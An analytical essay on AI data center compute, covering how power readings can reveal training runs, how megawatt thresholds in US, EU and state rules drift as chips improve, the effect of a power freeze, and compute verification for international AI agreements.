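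A developer's models can also serve users on chips outside the developer's own computing capacity. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers, and OpenAI's reported capacity probably does not include the chips used for this. Epoch AI estimates that including them could raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most.

To deal with this problem, Epoch AI now estimates use separately from ownership. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the figures cover the capacity five large developers use, whether they own or rent it. But its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* combines research, training and serving in each developer's total. The data can correct a mistake about which developer uses the capacity, but the total is only an upper limit on the capacity used for a training run.

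### When one run uses several sites

A limit based on one site can also be too low, because a developer can spread a run across several sites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, while the largest site in the world had 470,000. A limit based on that site alone would have understated the computing power OpenAI could in principle have used for one run by a factor of at least 3.6.

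In one common arrangement, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data. After each step, or after several, the sites exchange and combine the changes they have calculated. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model requires sending 2 terabytes. This takes 1.6 seconds over a 10-terabit-per-second link between two sites and 16 seconds over a 1-terabit-per-second link. If a step takes 20 seconds, transfers over the slower link could take up almost half the training time unless the chips keep calculating while the data moves.

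Developers already train models across multiple sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in several data centers. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin by optical fiber so that it can run a single job across both. Epoch AI estimates their capacity at 769,000 and 446,000 H100e, respectively. On those estimates, the two sites together could complete a run of 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, compared with 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP for Atlanta alone. The gain would be smaller if the connection slowed training.

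Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because one site can update the model while others use recent copies of it to attempt tasks, and the attempts contain much less data than the model's parameters. A safer upper limit therefore adds up the computing capacity of all the sites a developer can use. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that gives about 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. This limit is harder to exceed than one based on a single site, but it is even further above the size of a typical run.

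### What power readings over time can add

A site's power use may change when a training run starts, even though its capacity does not. Anyone with access to the meter could check its readings for signs of training.

A site's total electricity use is a weak clue to the size of a training run. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing capacity to power, a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization uses about 44,000 MWh of IT energy. If the site's computers draw 71% of their power capacity on average, the share Epoch AI assumes in its cost model, they use about 6.5 million MWh a year. The run would account for 0.7% of that, too little to stand out from ordinary changes in use.

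The timing of power use is more informative. The chips in a large training run use less power while they exchange results and wait for one another, so the site's demand falls and rises with each step, typically over a few seconds. Demand also drops suddenly when a fault stops the run or the chips pause to save a copy of the model. In its 2024 description of training Llama 3, Meta said such synchronized changes could shift a data center's demand by tens of megawatts almost instantly.

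Serving looks different because millions of people send requests at different moments. Their individual effects mostly cancel out, leaving a smoother pattern that follows the users' day. A site full of small experiments is also fairly steady. If N equal jobs vary independently, their combined variation relative to the total shrinks as follows:

Variation of the site = variation of one job / √N

Suppose the power draw of a single 100 MW training run varies by 15 MW around its average. If the site instead ran 100 jobs of 1 MW each, and each varied independently by the same percentage, the site's total would vary by only 1.5 MW.

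The size of the swings could also show how much of a site a run uses, which capacity alone cannot. If a training job's IT power falls by 30% during each exchange and New Carlisle's total falls by 60 MW, the job would use about 200 MW of equipment, or 158,000 H100e. If the swings continued for 20 days, the run would take about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, which is much closer to the size of real runs than the 90-day limit of 5.0 × 10^27. But if the job's power fell by only 15%, the same swings would imply twice as many chips.

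Such an observer would need readings at least once per second, taken inside the site or at its connection to the grid. Ordinary utility meters often record 15-minute averages, which hide cycles lasting a few seconds. These meters could still show a long run starting and stopping, or the daily rise and fall in power draw at a site that mainly serves users. A thermal satellite image shows less, because it captures a single moment and the cooling system smooths out short changes in heat.

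Rapid swings in power draw can damage generators and disturb the grid, so operators smooth them with batteries, energy storage inside the racks, or useless calculations that keep chips busy while they wait. The power draw of a site training a large model could therefore look steady from outside, even if nobody intended to hide the run. Readings from the racks would show more than readings from the grid connection.

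Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to distinguish training from serving users, because generating attempts at tasks involves the same kind of work as answering users. This work does not have to follow daily user demand, but a developer may run more of it at night, when fewer customers need the chips. Other large calculations, such as scientific simulations, can also make thousands of chips start and stop together. A power reading is therefore better evidence that a large synchronized job is running than that a particular company is training a new model.

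### How training and serving compete for the same megawatts

At a power-limited site that is already full, chips that serve users can't be used for training. A developer with rising sales therefore has to reduce research, find another site or get more computation from the same power. Demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

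The amount of training at a site can change substantially while its megawatts stay the same. For example, a site with 100 units of computing capacity might use 60 to serve users and 40 for training and experiments. If user demand grows by half and the owner meets all of it, serving takes 90 units and leaves 10 for training and experiments.

If the owner also installs chips that do twice as much computation per megawatt, the results depend on how much of the gain goes to users:

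| Situation | Total capacity | Serving | Training and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Serving grows 50%, same chips | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| New chips, serving stays the same | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| New chips, serving grows 2.5-fold | 200 | 150 | 50 |

Doubling the site's capacity multiplies the computing available for research by 3.5 if serving stays the same, but raises it by only a quarter if serving grows 2.5-fold. An outsider who detected the refit and correctly doubled their estimate of the site's capacity would still not know how much of the increase went to research. The table assumes that the new chips speed up both kinds of work equally. NVIDIA's claims for Vera Rubin suggest larger gains in serving, which would leave more capacity for training with the same number of users.

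The owner would ideally divide the chips between training and serving so that one more chip would be equally valuable in either use. A popular new model can lead the owner to move chips to serving, while a competitor's better model can make the next training run more urgent. The owner can reassign chips faster than the power supply can change, because moving work between suitable chips mainly requires different software. Some chips can even switch daily, serving customers during working hours and running experiments overnight.

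*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses this flexibility in a proposal for slowing AI development. In its example, a company reduces the share of its computing power used for research that makes models more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Most of the rest then goes to safety work. At New Carlisle, the same shares would reduce the capacity for capabilities research from about 524,000 to 155,000 H100e without removing any chips.

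The site's power draw might fall slightly, because serving uses less of its reserved power than training does. But if the operator uses the spare power to run extra racks, the site's total draw may stay near its limit.

As a company grows, the share of its computing power that goes to training can fall while the amount rises. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company whose spending quadruples in a year could halve the share it devotes to training and still spend twice as much on training. A site with fixed power and the same chips cannot grow this way, so any increase in serving must come from idle chips, training or other research.

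## Laws, caps and monitoring based on megawatts

Most recent US rules for large data centers use megawatts to decide which sites they cover. Lawmakers chose that unit mainly to protect the grid and its customers, and it works well for that purpose. It works much less well for limiting or monitoring AI, because a company can move chips from serving users to training, or replace them all, without changing how much power a site draws.

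### Megawatts, chips and FLOP

A rule can count a site's power, the chips inside it or the FLOP that go into training one model.

| Unit | What it measures | Who can check it | Effect of better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megawatts | Size of a site | Utilities, permit offices, satellite analysts | More computation for the same number |
| Chips, in H100e | Computing capacity | Chip makers, customs officers, inspectors | Little change in meaning |
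| Training FLOP | Size of one training run | The developer, or an auditor with its records | No change in meaning, but the run costs less |

A cap on the number of chips also goes out of date. A cap of 100,000 chips would allow 100,000 H100e at a site with H100s and about 880,000 H100e at a site with Rubin GPUs. Setting the cap in H100e removes most of this problem, although the conversion still depends on the number format.

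President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting rule for computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At 8-bit speeds, the threshold equals about 50,500 H100e. As chips became more efficient, the rule would have covered sites with less power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, a site would need 88 MW to reach the threshold with H100s, 50 MW with GB200s and 25 MW with Vera Rubin systems.

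Thresholds in FLOP apply to models rather than sites. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. Better chips do not change the number of operations in a training run, but better algorithms can reach the same performance with fewer operations. If the computation needed for a given performance falls threefold each year, a developer can match today's 10^26 FLOP model in three years with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

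### Power thresholds in current and proposed rules

The highest US threshold is for government support rather than restrictions. The Trump administration's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) offers financial support and faster permits to AI projects that need more than 100 MW of new load. A refit that doubles a site's computation without adding load does not qualify.

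A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, sets planning and connection rules for customers that request more than 75 MW at a single site, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. The state's utility commission may lower that threshold (COMPASS, a University of Texas program, 2025). Customers must also tell the utility if they are seeking a similar connection elsewhere in Texas, which should expose some speculative requests.

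The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, prefers a lower threshold. In June 2026 it directed six regional grid operators to propose reforms for large customers, according to RMI, an energy research group. In its order to PJM, one of the six, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC suggests defining a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak load of at least 50 MW at one site. The definition would exclude sites that share a grid connection with a power plant, because FERC is handling those in a separate case. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that growth.

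New York's moratorium applies to sites that "consume or can consume 50 megawatts or more", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), so an owner cannot avoid it by leaving capacity unused. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) explains that the order pauses environmental permits while the state writes common standards. The pause covers expansions but not local permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, and it exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research.

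The stricter bill, from the New York State Assembly, was still on its way to Governor Hochul in early December. According to *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026), it would stop the state's environmental department for one year from issuing permits to data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Changes to existing permits and sites where construction has already begun would be exempt. A separate part would require data centers of 5 MW or more to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, and 90% from 2040.

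Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill most directly aimed at AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to the Associated Press report in PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

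The Senate bill covers a site of any size if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites above 20 MW that can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack or that cool individual components with liquid. Inspectors could apply this second test by looking at the equipment, without finding out what the computers are doing. An air-cooled hall wired for 17.7 kW per rack, the amount Meta allowed for 16 H100s, would fall outside the second test but not the first.

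The EU sets its threshold much lower because it asks only for information. Its revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report figures such as floor area, installed power, energy use and water use each year. They do not have to report the number or type of their AI chips.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | What counts | Effect |
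|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2025 | More than 100 MW | New load for AI | Financial support and faster permits |
| Texas SB 6, 2025 | More than 75 MW | Requested connection at one site | Planning and connection rules |
| FERC order to PJM, 2026 | 50 MW or more | Peak load of a new customer | Proposed definition for new grid rules |
| New York executive order, 2026 | 50 MW or more | Power a site uses or can use | Pause on state environmental permits |
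| New York bill, 2026 | 20 MW or more | Peak demand | One-year pause on state permits |
| US Senate bill, 2026 | More than 20 MW, with dense racks or liquid cooling | Rated capacity or peak load | Ban on construction and upgrades |
| EU directive, 2023 | 500 kW or more | Installed IT power | Yearly reporting |

Only the Senate bill would clearly stop a refit at constant power, because it bans "upgrading" existing AI data centers as well as building new ones. It does not define "upgrading", so it is unclear whether an owner could replace a failed chip with a newer model. FERC's definition covers new customers, and New York's bill exempts permit changes. An owner who refits the building but keeps the same power connection could therefore avoid most of the rules in the table.

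Another reason the EU's efficiency reports don't show the effect of a refit is that the directive uses PUE, which doesn't account for how much work the computers do. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026) criticize this use of PUE in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI*. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and 20 MW of overhead, a PUE of 1.2. If new chips did the same work with 50 MW and the overhead fell to 12 MW, the site would save 58 MW, but its PUE would worsen to 1.24.

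Onitiu and colleagues also argue that PUE encourages companies to build larger, more power-hungry sites to keep reporting good scores. They support this claim with an illustrative example rather than measurements. Companies have much stronger reasons to build large sites, so PUE probably has little influence on their size.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Chip efficiency hardly matters for rules about the grid, because a 50 MW data center in 2030 will need about as much transmission and generation as one did in 2023. It does matter for rules about AI, since a 50 MW data center can do more computation every year as chips become more efficient.

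The table below shows the computing capacity of sites filled with H100s (the leading chip of 2023), Vera Rubin systems from 2026, or hypothetical equipment from 2030. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for every site because most of these rules count a site's total power.

| Total power | 2023 equipment | 2026 equipment | 2030, at 20% a year | 2030, at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 11,000 H100e | 41,000 H100e | 85,000 H100e | 158,000 H100e |
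| 50 MW | 29,000 H100e | 103,000 H100e | 213,000 H100e | 394,000 H100e |
| 100 MW | 57,000 H100e | 205,000 H100e | 425,000 H100e | 788,000 H100e |

At 40% growth a year, the computing capacity that 100 MW can power grows almost 14-fold in seven years. A 20 MW site built in 2030 would have more capacity than a 50 MW site with the best chips of 2026. These figures are for new equipment, but many sites that open in 2026 contain GB200s, which would give a 100 MW site about 101,000 H100e.

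This drift can change which training runs a threshold covers. At 40% utilization and with 8-bit numbers, a 50 MW site full of H100s would take 51 days to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run. With Vera Rubin systems it would take 14 days, and with 2030 equipment, assuming efficiency improves by 40% a year, less than four. A developer could therefore build just below New York's 50 MW threshold and still train a model as large as most recent frontier models.

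Developers can also divide a large project into several smaller ones. The Senate bill adds together neighboring or "otherwise connected" sites under common control, which would stop a company from calling each building a separate data center. It is less clear whether "connected" includes two distant sites joined by optical fiber. Two linked 45 MW sites with Vera Rubin systems would together have about 185,000 H100e, though neither would reach 50 MW.

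### Lower thresholds or chip records

A legislature could write the expected efficiency gains into the law:

Threshold in year t = original threshold / (1 + yearly improvement)^t

If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a threshold of 50 MW in 2026 would need to fall to about 26 MW in 2028 and 13 MW in 2030 to keep representing about 103,000 H100e. Lowering the threshold on this schedule is simple to administer and gives developers plenty of notice.

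Lowering the threshold over time also requires lawmakers to predict how fast chips will improve. If they planned for 40% and the true rate was 20%, the 13 MW threshold would represent only 55,000 H100e in 2030. If they planned for 20% and the true rate was 40%, the threshold would be 24 MW and would represent 190,000 H100e.

A falling threshold also covers more sites that have little to do with frontier AI. A 13 MW site still filled with H100s would have about 7,500 H100e, less than a tenth of the intended amount. An ordinary data center of that size, with about 1,100 racks drawing 10 kW each, might have no AI chips. The Senate bill's tests for dense racks and liquid cooling would exclude many such sites, but chip makers and data center designers can change both features.

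Regulators could instead adjust the megawatt figure as evidence arrives. Texas's utility commission can already do this, though it would normally act to protect the grid rather than to regulate AI. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission change the Act's FLOP threshold as hardware or algorithms improve. With this discretion, regulators don't need a long-range forecast, but they have to act in time, often over the objections of the companies concerned.

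A more reliable remedy is to use a low power threshold only to decide who must report, then base stricter duties on the chips they report. Operators would file the number and type of their chips and update the filing after a refit. A low reporting threshold is practical, since the EU already collects information from sites with as little as 500 kW of IT power. That is enough to run Vera Rubin equipment equivalent to about 1,200 H100s.

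Power data would then help expose false reports. Suppose a site can draw 50 MW but its operator reports only 20,000 H100s. Those chips need about 35 MW with all overheads, so inspectors could ask what the remaining 15 MW is for. It might be for storage, spare capacity or undeclared chips. Sales records from chip makers would provide another check.

The Senate bill comes close to this arrangement but omits the most useful part, which is reporting the number and type of chips. It would require quarterly public reports on each site's energy use, water use, heat, noise and jobs, and let the energy secretary issue subpoenas and inspect sites to verify them. Companies would probably resist publishing chip data, because competitors could use it to estimate a company's costs and plans, but they could file it confidentially with the government.

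### What a freeze on new power would do

Pauses on new data centers raise the question of how quickly AI companies could still increase their computation if governments stopped sites from adding power.

In a November 2026 article on the news site Huxiu, the Chinese technology publication GeekPark imagined that the United States froze every data center project that had not started construction, while projects already under way continued and chips remained plentiful. In this scenario, the power use of US data centers would rise from about 60 GW today and level off at 120–150 GW around 2028. The scenario is extreme but extends a real trend, since states whose new governors had promised pauses accounted for 41% of planned US capacity. GeekPark concedes that many of the planned projects are speculative, so the freeze would remove less real capacity than the planned total.

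The article measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how well algorithms use it:

Growth in effective compute = growth in computation × improvement in algorithms

GeekPark assumes that, without a freeze, computation grows 4- to 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold. With no new power, it assumes that chips still become twice as efficient each year. Combined with the 3-fold improvement in algorithms, that makes effective compute grow about 6-fold a year.

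The assumed doubling of chip efficiency each year is too high. GeekPark derived it by comparing the yearly growth in frontier training runs' computation (4- to 5-fold) with the growth in their power use (2.2- to 2.9-fold). But a run's computation can also grow because the run lasts longer, achieves higher utilization or uses numbers with fewer bits, none of which makes the chips themselves twice as efficient. If chip efficiency grew at Epoch AI's long-run rate of 1.4-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold.

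Even 4.2-fold growth assumes that owners replace all their chips every year. The earlier example fleet, which refits one fifth of its power each year, is more realistic. Its computing capacity grows by 8% in the first year and 40% in the fifth. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, effective compute would grow 3.2-fold in the first year, and annual growth would only gradually approach 4.2-fold.

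| Scenario | Growth in computation per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeekPark, no freeze | 4- to 5-fold | 12- to 15-fold | 250,000- to 760,000-fold |
| GeekPark, freeze | 2-fold | 6-fold | 7,800-fold |
| Freeze, chips improve 40% a year | 1.4-fold | 4.2-fold | 1,300-fold |
| Same, with gradual refits | 1.08-fold, rising to 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold, rising to 4.2-fold | 750-fold |
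| Freeze, no refits | None | 3-fold | 240-fold |

With gradual refits, the difference between 6-fold and 4.2-fold becomes a tenfold difference after five years. The last row shows what would happen if a law also banned upgrades, as the Senate bill would. Most of the remaining growth in every freeze scenario comes from algorithms, so the totals depend heavily on the threefold rate. A freeze might slow that rate, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas.

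The first row probably overstates the effect of a freeze because it uses the growth rate of individual training runs, whereas a freeze limits total capacity for all uses. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, which would give about 10-fold growth in effective compute. Companies also probably couldn't find the money and chips to sustain either rate for five more years.

A freeze would work best against sites larger than any now under construction. GeekPark expects it not to affect models through 2027, but to block the multi-gigawatt training runs that companies might want between 2028 and 2030. Those runs would come later than the article suggests if companies keep training most models with only a small part of their capacity. A company that could not add power could still make its next run several times larger by giving it more of an existing site, leaving less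 for experiments or users.

A power cap might limit serving users less than training, because new chips improve token output more than peak speed. In a CoreWeave test cited by GeekPark, Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 on one DeepSeek model at the same response speed. CoreWeave is a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA's chips, so it has an interest in the result. If other models showed even part of that gain, owners could serve far more users with the same power and keep more chips for training.

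Owners could also convert ordinary data centers to AI, since the 60 GW in GeekPark's calculation includes data centers of every kind. New sites could generate their own electricity if the freeze covered only grid connections. And companies could build abroad. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses the Carnegie Endowment's financial model of data centers to rank countries, with the United States and the United Arab Emirates at the top. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

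That model compares the returns from one typical site and doesn't account for how many gigawatts each country could supply. Building abroad would therefore replace only part of the frozen US capacity at first. The Senate bill tries to prevent this shift by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. Without such a ban, a freeze in one country affects the location of new data centers more than the total amount companies build.

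### Power data in international agreements

A freeze that covered several countries would need a way to detect cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods, including energy monitoring, satellite images, customs data, whistleblowers and inspections of data centers. It describes energy monitoring as looking for patterns of electricity use that suggest a large group of AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends satellite images as part of a wider set of tools, because permits and company announcements can be wrong.

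There are good reasons to give power an important place among these methods. A gigawatt site needs substations, large cooling equipment and either transmission lines or a fuel supply. These are hard to hide and take months or years to build, so other countries would have some warning. An electricity meter is simple, and its readings reveal nothing about a model's design, so a government that wouldn't let inspectors into a data hall might still accept a meter outside.

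A site's power supply also limits how far its owner can mislead an inspector. A site that can draw only 100 MW cannot run 200 MW of chips, however the owner describes them. Inspectors who did not know the type of chip could assume the most efficient one available and calculate the most computation the site could do.

A worrying amount of computation no longer requires a conspicuous site, which weakens monitoring from above. The Federation of American Scientists' study concentrates on data centers of at least 50–100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual signs. A 50 MW site with Vera Rubin systems can already complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. As chips improve, more of the sites capable of such runs will be too small to recognize from above. A government could also place a data center beside a factory that already uses hundreds of megawatts, making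 the extra demand difficult to distinguish from the factory's own.

An electricity meter cannot show whether a site is training a forbidden model or answering users' questions, and batteries can hide the rapid power swings that large training runs cause. These limits matter most for agreements that restrict how companies use their chips. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, for example, a company could use almost the same amount of electricity whether or not it kept its promise to cut capabilities research. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of the jobs run on its chips or monitoring devices inside the data center.

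Strict limits rely even less on power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes capping training runs at 10^24 FLOP and monitoring any group of chips with more than 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing capacity. Sixteen H100s need about 23 kW of IT power, slightly more than two ordinary server racks use. Two Rubin GPUs exceed that limit while using about 7 kW. No satellite or national grid operator could find such a group from its electricity use, so enforcement would have to begin with chip factories and sales records.

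Power readings become more useful once a country has declared its chips. A site that declares 50,000 H100e of GB200 equipment should need about 41 MW of IT power. If its meter regularly showed 60 MW, inspectors would have a specific reason to look for undeclared chips. A reading of 25 MW would be harder to interpret, because some of the declared chips might be idle, running at reduced power or installed somewhere else.
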